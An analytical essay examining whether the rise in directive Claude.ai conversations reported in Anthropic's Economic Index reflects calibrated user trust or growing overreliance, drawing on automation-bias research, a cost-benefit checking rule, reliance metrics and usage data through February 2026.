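# Rising directive use of AI: calibrated trust or growing overreliance?

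## What directive use is and how its rise has been explained

Claude is a family of large language models, made by the American company Anthropic, that write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. People can use it on Claude.ai, a chat website with free and paid accounts, or through Claude Code, a programming tool in which the model works through a job largely by itself. Businesses can also send it requests from their own software. Since early 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how they divide the work with it. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" when the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. According to the Index, the share of Claude.ai conversations that were directive rose from 27% to 39% between late 2024 and August 2025.

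People may be handing more work to AI models because the models make fewer mistakes. They may also be checking the work less than the remaining mistakes warrant. The rise in directive use fits either explanation, partly because of what Anthropic counted.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The scheme comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025). They used Clio, an Anthropic tool, to assign each conversation to one of five types. Claude classifies the conversations in Clio, and researchers see only aggregated results. They call two of the types automation, where Claude carries out the task with little human involvement, and the other three augmentation, where the person and Claude work together.

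| Type | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task, with little further exchange | Asks Claude to format a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Reports back what happened when they tried the output | Pastes in a failing script, tries the repair, pastes in the next error message |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a piece of work together with Claude | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics to go in it |
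| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Brings their own work for review | Asks whether the logic of a database query is correct |

In the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, most directive conversations involved writing or generating other content. Business emails and schoolwork, such as geometry problems, were common. Some directive tasks need much more checking than others, because bad formatting in a document is obvious at a glance but an error in a geometry proof can be easy to miss.

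Classifying a conversation as automation or augmentation doesn't establish whether the user checked the output. In a feedback loop, the user runs the code and sees whether it breaks, which tests the output, but the conversation still counts as automation. Task iteration counts as augmentation, yet it can go on for twenty messages about the tone of a marketing plan without the user verifying any of the plan's figures. Validation is the easiest type to misread because it involves Claude checking the user's work, so the size of that category doesn't measure how often users check Claude's.

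The classification also covers only the conversation itself. Handa and colleagues could not observe whether people fact-checked a response against other sources, pasted code straight into a project, or used a draft only as inspiration. They pointed out that users may edit the output elsewhere, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than the 57% they measured. The same directive conversation could come from a lawyer who then looks up every case in the draft or from one who files it unread.

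### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators developed most of the vocabulary for this problem long before chatbots. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

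Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a language model means acting on its output. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because turning it on takes too much time or effort, and someone with a deadline in ten minutes may send off a model's draft they do not especially trust.

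The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is a good reason not to infer how carefully people check from how trusting they say they are, although one experiment does not establish that trusting people are better monitors.

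Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the system's capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A person with highly specific trust might rely on Claude to tidy a spreadsheet but doubt its legal citations, while a person with unspecific trust has the same confidence in everything it does. That confidence could be right for Claude on average and still be wrong for most particular tasks.

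Overreliance here means accepting AI output, or delegating to AI, with less checking than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong on a stated set of tasks. Accepting an output without checking it is therefore not overreliance if errors are rare and minor enough.

Automation bias, one of two well-studied tendencies that can produce overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it in aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on wrong advice. The report also finds evidence of it in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, though the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for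 the result.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than an ideal monitor with the same information would. Someone who reads Claude's first ten summaries closely, finds nothing wrong and skims the eleventh isn't necessarily complacent, because an ideal monitor might do the same.

### Anthropic's explanations, and other people's

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., September 2025) tentatively offered three explanations for the rise.

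Appel and colleagues first considered whether better models could explain the rise. If Claude anticipates better what people want and produces good work at the first attempt, users need fewer follow-up requests, and more conversations end after a single exchange. The report has some indirect evidence for this. Tasks that involve creating new code grew from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging and error-correction tasks fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues took this as a possible sign that models had become more reliable, leaving people less to repair. But users who stop looking for bugs also do less debugging, so the shift could come from better code or from less careful users.

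They next suggested learning by doing, in which people become more confident about handing over complete tasks as they gain experience. Their third suggestion, which gets only a sentence, was that the user base had changed. If people who joined in 2025 delegated more than existing users, the directive share would rise even if no individual changed their habits. Later data fit poorly with a simple learning explanation. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less directive than newer users.

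Overreliance is not among the three explanations, which is understandable because Appel and colleagues were asking about jobs. They wanted to distinguish better models from learning by doing because better models could displace workers who perform the automated tasks, while learning by doing could raise wages for workers who adapt well. Their question did not cover whether the delegated work was correct or whether anyone checked it.

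In its shorter summary for the public, Anthropic went further, writing that the increase suggested "a rapid increase in AI's responsibility (and in users' trust)" and that people were probably more willing to accept a first attempt because the models had improved. This is close to the calibrated-trust reading, in which trust follows quality. However, Anthropic inferred users' trust from their behaviour, and the summary gives no measure of whether trust rose more or less than quality.

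More worried interpretations have come from outside the company. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), a paper about declining human attention, cites the Economic Index as evidence of a "declining delegation threshold", meaning roughly that people now turn to AI for tasks they could easily do alone. Its figures combine directive and feedback loop use, the two kinds of automation, which together rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 45% in November. This is a weak argument for overreliance. People can often spot mistakes most readily in tasks they could easily do alone, so those may be the safest tasks to delegate. A falling threshold can be a fair reason to worry about skills and attention, but it does not show that users accept wrong answers.

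Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a more direct case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that when people supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps without human direction, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users face a stream of approval requests and stop reading them closely. They also practise the underlying task less, so they lose the skill and the grasp of the situation needed to catch errors. The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

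If Mitchell and colleagues are right, growing delegation would tend to produce overreliance even among people who began with well-calibrated trust. But their position paper draws on findings from many settings to support a general claim, and a directive chat about an email involves far less monitoring than an agent running for an hour. Their mechanism is a reason to take the overreliance reading seriously, but it is not evidence about the 12-point rise.

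### The two readings

On the calibrated-trust reading, Claude's error rate fell on the tasks people bring to it, users noticed, and they reduced their checking by no more than the improvement and the stakes justified. On Lee and See's graph, they moved up along the diagonal. They may also have moved up towards it, if they trusted the models less in 2024 than the models' reliability justified.

On the overreliance reading, users now check less than the error rate and the stakes call for, and the rise in directive conversations partly reflects a growing shortfall in checking. Users have moved above the diagonal, or further above it. Evidence that people missed many of Claude's mistakes in August 2025 would not show that overreliance is growing, because they may have missed just as many the year before.

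Improvements in models don't settle whether rising directive use reflects calibrated trust or overreliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong and users catch half of the mistakes, so 10 get through. A new model gets only 10 wrong. If users still catch half, 5 get through. If the better model reassures users so much that they check less and catch only one, 9 get through, and nearly all of the improvement is lost. Checking less could still be sensible if checking takes a lot of effort and the mistakes are trivial, so whether users rely too much on the model depends on that effort and how serious the mistakes are, as well as on error rates.

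Both readings can be true at once. A programmer who delegates a script to Claude and then runs a good set of tests on it may have perfectly calibrated trust, while a student who hands in Claude's geometry proof unread does not, yet both conversations count as directive. The same person can also be right to trust Claude's formatting but wrong to trust its citations. A very large sample of conversations can include many cases of both calibrated trust and overreliance, so the useful question is how much of the rise comes from which users and tasks.

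Some of the rise may reflect neither calibrated trust nor overreliance, because a product change can alter how people converse without altering how much they trust the model. Claude.ai gained web search in March 2025 and a Research mode in April, both before the August sample. Someone who used to find sources, paste them in and ask follow-up questions could now make a single request. That conversation would look more directive even if the user read the result as sceptically as before.

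Later comparisons suggest that product effects can be large. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people producing the same kinds of output in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code users' choice of stronger models does not fully explain the difference. Among conversations served by Sonnet, one of Anthropic's model lines, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale of model autonomy, and Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the underlying model. Autonomy is a different measure from the directive share, and people who choose Claude Code may already be more inclined to delegate, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 2025 rise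 came from product changes.

Product changes may also reduce directive use. When the directive share dropped back to 32% in November 2025, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory might have encouraged more collaborative use. Neither this drop over three months nor the earlier rise is, on its own, good evidence that users' trust in Claude changed.

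## Theory: when checking less is rational

Checking AI output takes time, and if the model is usually right, most checks find no errors. A short calculation shows when skipping them is sensible.

### The checking rule

Suppose someone must decide whether to check an output from Claude before using it. Let e be the error rate, d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the effort the check takes. Both L and c can be measured in minutes of the user's time.

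If the user skips the check, an error gets through with probability e, so the expected loss is eL. If the user checks, they pay c every time, and an error still gets through when the output is wrong and the check misses it, which has probability e(1 − d). The expected cost of checking is then c + e(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper option when

c + e(1 − d)L < eL, which simplifies to **e·d·L > c**.

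The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Dividing both sides by d·L gives the threshold c/(d·L), and checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above it.

If a check takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour, the threshold error rate is 6/(0.8 × 60), or 12.5%. The table shows four users who each apply the rule to their own estimate of the error rate.

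| Situation | True error rate | Loss from an uncaught error | Does the user check? | Uncaught errors per 100 tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 60 minutes | Yes | 4 | 8.4 minutes |
| Better model | 10% | 60 minutes | No | 10 | 6 minutes |
| Older model, but the user believes the error rate is 10% | 20% | 60 minutes | No | 20 | 12 minutes |
| Better model, higher stakes | 10% | 600 minutes | Yes | 2 | 18 minutes |

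With the older model, the user spends 6 minutes checking each task and loses another 2.4 minutes on average to errors that the check misses. With the better model, the user would lose 7.2 minutes per task by checking and 6 by not checking, so a rational user stops checking. The better model makes half as many errors, but uncaught errors rise from 4 to 10 per 100 tasks. The user still saves 2.4 minutes per task compared with before. A rise in uncaught errors therefore does not by itself show overreliance.

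The user with the mistaken belief behaves exactly like the user of the better model but loses 12 minutes per task, when checking would have reduced that to 8.4. Telling these two users apart would take evidence about the true error rate, because their conversations would look the same.

When the stakes are higher, a calibrated user of the better model keeps checking. If an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.25%, and skipping the check would waste an average of 60 minutes per task.

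The threshold also means that small improvements in accuracy can produce large changes in behaviour. A user facing the first of these tasks should check at an error rate of 13% and stop at 12%. Users differ in their stakes and checking skills, so they would not all stop at once, but many may be close to their thresholds when a new model arrives. So a rapid rise in directive use does not by itself show that people overreacted to a modest improvement.

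### Repairs, long outputs and learning

The simple rule treats an error as harmless once the user catches it, but someone still has to fix it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a more general version. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check with some amount of effort s. The worker's net gain from checking is

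e·φ(s)·[(b + ℓ)p − C] − V(s).

Here φ(s) is the chance of catching an error with effort s, and V(s) is the cost of that effort. The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure. After catching an error, the worker redoes the task at a cost of C and gets it right with probability p. The expression in square brackets corresponds to L in the simple rule.

This version implies that catching an error is worth less to someone who can't repair it. A novice who asks Claude for a program they couldn't write has a low p and a high C, so checking helps them less than it would help an expert. But they can paste the bug back into the chat and ask Claude to fix it, which makes the repair much easier. Huang and colleagues also assume that each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors and is more burdensome than the last. As a model improves, a rational user would usually cut back on the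 most laborious checks first and may still skim for obvious mistakes.

Longer outputs take more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to be free of errors or to contain two false claims. A reader who wants to be 80% sure that the document is clean must check 5 claims if it has 10, but 40 if it has 80. For 90% confidence, the numbers are 7 and 53. A user who gets a long report from a single request may therefore have good reason to check it less than they would a paragraph, even if both are equally likely to contain an error. The calculation assumes that the reader's checks are perfect, and real checks would leave more doubt.

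Users can also discard an output. Suppose a right answer saves the user 60 minutes, a wrong one wastes 60 minutes if used, and a perfect check takes 6. Checking is then the best choice only if the answer has between a 10% and a 90% chance of being right. Discarding the answer is better below that range, and trusting it is better above. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives the same pattern for systems that can run a resource-intensive check after seeing a quick, fallible score. The range shrinks as checks take more effort. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) proves that beyond a certain level of effort, verification is never strictly the best choice, and readers choose only between trusting a source and ignoring it. In the example, that happens once the check takes 30 minutes.

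A better model can therefore lead to more checking at first. For example, people who used to ignore AI for legal research might start using it and look up every citation. They would stop looking up citations only after the model improved further.

All of this assumes that users know the error rate, which they often have to guess from experience. Ten correct outputs in a row are weak evidence of a low error rate, because this happens about 35% of the time when the rate is 10% and 11% of the time when it is 20%. When errors are rarer, users need many more outputs to tell a good model from one with twice the error rate. Checking one output also helps the user decide what to do with the next hundred, so occasional spot checks can make sense even when a single check isn't worth it under the rule. A user who never checks may fail to notice that a model has become worse at their kind of task.

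### Complacency and the optimal monitor

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing an automated system's failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. An operator with many instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal operator would look at the automated system and then show that the actual operator looked less often.

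Without that comparison, the accusation amounts to blaming the operator "for failure to detect signals", Moray and Inagaki wrote in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The cause may be poor system design. The same reasoning applies to the user in the table who stops checking the better model and so catches none of its errors, because an optimal checker in the same position would catch none either.

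*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates optimal monitoring for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. Earlier research had found that people monitored poorly when automation was constantly and highly reliable. Compared with the model, participants with such automation did monitor less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that they were growing complacent.

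In the sampling model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the checking rule a lower error rate can make it right to stop checking altogether. Two researchers who set up the costs differently could therefore arrive at different optimal strategies and disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, kept the concept of complacency and explained it through attention. Their review found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This helps predict when people will miss failures, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because having other urgent tasks is also a good reason to look away from a system that usually works.

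In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses, safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label of complacency with two questions: did the person perceive the risk, and if so, did they choose to tolerate it? One example in the Aerossurance article is a 2015 near miss between a train and a track crew near Doncaster. The crew had walked back from their work site without incident earlier that day while trains were running, so they assumed it would be safe to do it again after lunch. They seem to have misjudged the risk from very little experience. A crew that knew the danger and accepted it to save time would have made a different mistake, or possibly no mistake, depending on the risk and on who would be hurt.

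Nobody has measured the error rate, stakes and checking costs of every Claude conversation, so users can't be fully compared with an optimal checker. Weaker tests are still possible, because whatever the exact values of c and d, a rational user should check more as the stakes rise, and should not check less on a task where the error rate, stakes and cost of checking have stayed the same.

### Measuring reliance

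Most experiments on AI advice use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten of them took the traditional approach, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The two basic numbers are the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and the share of right outputs that they reject. Both are necessary because someone who rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer but gets no benefit from the AI.

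These measures count every accepted error as a failure, even if catching it would have taken more effort than it was worth. The rational user of the better model accepts 100% of its wrong outputs, and so scores about as badly as possible on the traditional measure.

Another 10 of the studies took account of what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. In this approach, described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants give an initial answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. The initial answer matters because someone who gave the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing its advice did not get that answer by relying on it.

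Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how much people rely on AI from how well they choose when to do so. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is the one that a perfectly rational person would have with the same information. Guo and colleagues then split a person's shortfall in performance into two parts:

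- **Reliance loss** is what even a rational person would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- **Discrimination loss** is the rest of the shortfall, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 60, the person is right on 40, and there is enough information to tell who is right each time. A rational person follows the AI 60 times and gets all 100 right. A real user follows it 70 times, and it is right on 45 of those. The user is right on 15 of the other 30, for a total of 60. The best possible score when following the AI 70 times is 90, because the AI is right only 60 times. So following the AI too often accounts for 10 of the 40 lost points, and poor discrimination between its right and wrong answers accounts for the other 30.

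The user could even have the appropriate reliance level and do worse than if they had always followed the AI. Someone who followed it on 60 questions picked at random would get about 52 right.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice. The participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. They lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. Advising them to be more sceptical in general would probably not have helped much, because they needed better ways to tell which answers were wrong.

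The directive share is closer to a reliance level than to a measure of discrimination. If users now delegate more, they may be delegating about the right amount of work but the wrong tasks, or checking the formatting but not the citations. Guo's framework can't be used to settle this for most conversations because it requires the person to have their own answer to compare with the AI's, and someone who asks Claude for a finished contract usually doesn't have one.

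### When someone else bears the loss

The checking rule changes when the user does the checking but errors mostly harm other people. In the high-stakes task, an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes. If the user loses only 30 of those minutes and a colleague or client loses the other 570, the user's own threshold rises to 25%, although the threshold that counts everyone's losses is still 1.25%. With an error rate of 10%, the user skips the check and saves an average of 3.6 minutes per task, while everyone else loses an extra 45.6 minutes.

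This user may know the error rate exactly, and so have calibrated trust, but they are still overrelying on the model because they check less than the error rate and the full stakes warrant. Asking people how much they trust a model would not reveal this overreliance.

Huang and colleagues call this behaviour rational over-delegation, and in their model a better AI system can make it worse. In their illustrative example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time by hand, and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. A success is worth 8 units to the worker and 14 to the employer, while a failure loses the worker 6 and the employer 12. For a worker who is bad at spotting AI errors and loses 2.5 units to effort when doing the task by hand, delegating without a check is worth 3.1 units, compared with 2.0 for doing it by hand. The employer, who bears only 30% of the loss from the worker's effort,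 gets 4.9 units from the unchecked delegation instead of 6.75 from work done by hand.

This worker prefers to delegate once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, but the employer gains from unchecked delegation only above about 72%. If the AI had been right only 55% of the time, the worker would have done the task by hand, and the employer would have been better off. Workers who overestimate the AI make the problem worse because they delegate at even lower levels of accuracy.

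To show how real data could fit their model, Huang and colleagues used records of a clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts' labels on 17 cases when working alone and 15 with AI help, while the AI alone matched them on 14. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI, and the model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. This pattern illustrates the problem, since the clinician saves time while patients may be harmed. But accuracy fell by only two cases, which could easily be chance, and the exercise was not meant to test the model.

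Employers can try to pay for better checking, but this gets harder as models improve. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The checking rule gives a simplified version. Suppose an employer can't see whether a worker checks, and can only pay a bonus when the final output is right. If the worker fixes every error they catch, a check raises the chance of a right output by e·d, so the bonus must be at least c/(e·d) to make checking worthwhile. For the 6-minute check, the minimum bonus is 37.5 minutes' pay at an error rate of 20%, 75 minutes' at 10% and 750 minutes' at 1%. The employer pays it on nearly every task, because nearly every output is right.

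According to Bastani and Cachon, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better system, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or accepting occasional failures. Oversight takes less work if people can predict where the AI will fail, because they can check only those cases. Participants in Bansal's experiment lacked this ability. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) likewise identifies the usual incentives in human-AI decision-making as a structural cause of overreliance.

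Widespread use of the same model creates another risk that individual users have little reason to consider. *AI-Augmented Research* points out that everyone who reads the same AI summary gets the same answer, and therefore the same error. When ten analysts make independent mistakes, their colleagues may notice that the analyses disagree, but that warning sign is missing if all ten use the same faulty summary.

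### How checking can collapse in a population

People also learn how to use AI from each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates a population in which checking can disappear even though neither the AI nor the tasks change.

The simulation has 400 agents who each face 100 tasks in turn. On every task, an agent can solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the AI and check it. Checking takes more effort on harder tasks. Agents usually choose the option they expect to benefit them most, and they revise their estimate of the AI's quality as they go. An agent who checks learns whether the answer was right, partly right or wrong, while one who doesn't gets a weaker signal that makes the answer look better than it was.

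In the networked version, agents also see what their neighbours do. Biswas adds a bonus to the value of unchecked use, equal to a strength s times the share of an agent's neighbours who used the AI unchecked on the previous task. The bonus represents social proof, the sense that something is normal because others do it.

Biswas measured overreliance by assigning 1 to each wrong answer that an agent accepted unchecked and 0.5 to each partly right one, then averaging over all tasks. With a poor AI, hard tasks and no social proof, agents checked 29% of the time and the score was 0.30. As social proof (s) rose to 0.6, checking fell to 0.2% and the score rose to 0.52. Learning from neighbours' results alone made agents agree with each other about the AI, but the score stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected members.

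Biswas also analysed a simplified version with identical agents, in which the share u who skip checks settles where u = σ(θ(su − k)). σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θ measures how sharply agents respond to differences in payoff, and k is the advantage of being careful. If θs is above 4 and k falls within a certain range, the population can settle at either a low or a high level of unchecked use, depending on where it starts. In the full simulation, θs went as high as 6, but the population did not tip suddenly because its agents differed. Biswas therefore expects checking to erode gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden drop.

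The simulation also tested remedies, starting from a population with s = 0.3 in which agents checked only 4% of the time. Making checks easier raised this to 12%, and weakening social proof raised it to 17%. When seeing neighbours check made checking more attractive, agents ended up checking everything. The comparison favours visibility, though, because Biswas gave visible checking a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of the opposing social proof.

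Biswas acknowledges that the overreliance score has the same weakness as the traditional measure. If an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, accepting its answers unchecked can be the best policy and still produce a score of 0.15. Biswas therefore prefers to measure regret, the value lost compared with the best available choice. The two measures can rank AIs in opposite orders. In the version without a network, a good AI on hard tasks produced a lower overreliance score than a poor one (0.12 against 0.28) but much higher regret (0.44 against 0.17).

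The model shows that social proof alone can produce collective overreliance, but it assumes the strength of social proof rather than estimating it from data. People also use Claude.ai mostly in private, so they may see little of how others check. The effect seems more plausible in an office where colleagues openly paste AI drafts into shared documents. Because the simulation holds the AI's quality fixed, it can't show how much checking would fall during a period like 2025, when models were improving and some of the decline would have been rational.

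### What each reading predicts

People can over-rely on AI because they misjudge its error rate or follow habits and colleagues, or because they judge the rate correctly but other people bear the losses. These causes produce different evidence, so the table has a column for each. Its predictions are for tasks that take as much effort to check as they did before.

| What to examine | Calibrated trust | Overreliance from misjudgement or habit | Overreliance because others bear the loss |
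|---|---|---|---|
| Users' estimates of the error rate on a task | Close to the true rate | Too low, or accurate but ignored | Close to the true rate |
| Where unchecked delegation grows | Tasks where errors have become rare enough for the stakes | Also tasks where the error rate has hardly changed | Tasks where errors mostly hurt other people |
| Checking on high-stakes tasks | Continues unless errors are very rare | Falls there too | Continues only where the user would suffer |
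| Uncaught errors | May rise | Rise unless the model improves enough to offset the lost checks | May rise, mainly in work for others |
| Combined cost of checks and errors | As low as the user can make it | Higher than it would be with more checking | Low for the user, high for everyone together |
| Effect of telling users the true error rate | Little change | More checking, unless habit or colleagues' example prevents it | Little change |
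| Effect of making users answer for errors | Little change | More checking only if they recognise the risk | More checking |

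## Usage records: the rise to August 2025 and what followed

Directive use rose 12 points between two snapshots of Claude.ai usage. Three months after the second, more than half of that rise had disappeared.

### The series

Anthropic analysed more than four million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 for the first snapshot. A second round followed in February and March 2025. The round that produced the 39% figure covered a million conversations from August. Anthropic sampled another million from 13 to 20 November 2025 and a further million from 5 to 12 February 2026. Appel and colleagues drew the November sample from free accounts and the paid plans for individuals, Pro and Max, so it leaves out people who use Claude through an employer's plan.

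| Sample | Directive | Feedback loop | All automation | All augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | about 14% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | about 10% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | about 13% | 45% | 52% |

The feedback loop figures are automation minus directive use. Between 3% and 4% of conversations fitted none of the five types. The share of feedback loops fell while directive use grew, then mostly recovered. Users may have had fewer failures to report in August, or they may have tried the output less often.

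Random sampling error is far too small to explain these movements. In a random sample of a million conversations, a share of 39% has a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. But each round covered only about a week, so school holidays or a product launch could shift the result. Anthropic also switched to a newer Claude model for classification in both August and November. Classifying the August data with an older model gave an automation share of 45% instead of 49%, so the switches alone could account for a few points of either movement.

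In January 2026, Appel and colleagues concluded that use was still moving towards automation but that the "August spike overstated" the speed of the shift. Directive use rose by 5 points from the first round to November. An explanation of the 12-point rise in eight months therefore also needs to account for the reversal that followed.

Anthropic reported that augmentation, which had risen in the November round, rose slightly further in the February 2026 round because of increases in validation and learning. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

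Users also gave Claude slightly more autonomy in February, even though augmentation had increased. Both can rise together because autonomy measures how many decisions Claude makes, whereas augmentation and automation describe how the user and Claude divide the work. For example, asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves it little to decide, while a long collaboration on a website can involve many decisions by Claude.

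In June 2026, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations continuously and sorting them by what Claude produces, such as an explanation (17% of conversations in chat and Cowork), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). It also rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. The June report gives no new directive share, and uses the automation share only to compare survey respondents. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still showed 26 June as its last update. The published series on interaction types therefore ends in February 2026, and can't show how people divide work with models released since then.

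### The evidence that better models caused the rise

The shift from debugging to writing new code is the most specific evidence that people delegated more because Claude made fewer mistakes, but it looks less clear in detail. Appel and colleagues matched conversations to task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, then added up the relevant descriptions whose shares had changed by at least 0.2 percentage points.

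Of the 4.5-point growth in creating code, 3.4 points came from a single description, "write new programs or modify existing programs". Modifying a program can mean repairing it. Of the debugging descriptions, five became less common and two more common. Two nearly identical descriptions of correcting errors in existing software moved in opposite directions, one from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other from 4.8% to 2.7%. Some of the apparent change may therefore be noise in how Claude matched conversations to descriptions.

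Debugging did not keep declining, either. In November, modifying software to correct errors was the most common task on Claude.ai, at 6% of conversations. Because task descriptions overlap, it is hard to tell whether that was an increase since August, but the figure gives little support to the idea that users had much less to fix.

New features could produce the same shift without any change in error rates. Artifacts, a feature for building small applications inside Claude.ai, makes it easier to ask for a new program. Claude Code gives programmers another place to fix code. Anthropic reported in 2026 that coding was moving out of Claude.ai, although computer and mathematical tasks made up almost the same share of conversations in August 2025 (36.9%) as in the first round (37.2%). If programmers had already started taking repairs elsewhere by August, other coding must have replaced that work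 on Claude.ai.

Appel and colleagues also found that directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in task mix did not drive the trend. They took this as a sign that people had changed how they work with Claude. That inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't favour calibrated trust over overreliance. Such a broad rise would reflect calibrated trust only if Claude had improved enough in all those categories to justify it.

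It would also fit a general growth in confidence that had little to do with the task, or a product change that shortened everyone's conversations. The natural test would compare the growth in directive use on each task with the fall in Claude's error rate on that task. But Anthropic first published estimates of Claude's success in the November round, so there are no matching figures for the months when directive use rose.

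### The fall in November

Appel and colleagues thought that new features might have made use more collaborative. These included file creation, persistent memory and Skills, which lets users customise how Claude carries out their workflows. The explanation is plausible, because someone who receives a finished spreadsheet can open it, see that a column is missing and ask for a revision. Task iteration accounted for most of the increase in augmentation, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

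But Appel and colleagues offered it only as a possibility, and they didn't compare people who used the new features with people who didn't. Product explanations can also be made to fit almost any change after it has happened if some new features, such as web search, can raise the directive share and others, such as file creation, can lower it.

Augmentation edged up during these months even though Claude did not get worse. By November, Anthropic had a newer Sonnet model, which it used to classify that round's conversations. The February sample came three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, part of its most capable model line at the time, and in the same period as Opus 4.6.

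This counts against the simplest form of the calibrated-trust reading, in which better models lead directly to more delegation. The February data also fit poorly with a more careful form, in which people bring harder work to better models and errors remain common enough to justify staying involved. People were collaborating slightly more on Claude.ai even though they were bringing it slightly simpler work. The estimated education needed to understand their prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes.

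The simplest version of the overreliance reading also fits the data poorly. If unchecked delegation is a habit that spreads or erodes people's ability to supervise, the directive share should keep rising or at least stay high, but it fell 7 points in three months. Overreliance could still have grown during that time, because people can iterate with an AI without checking its work.

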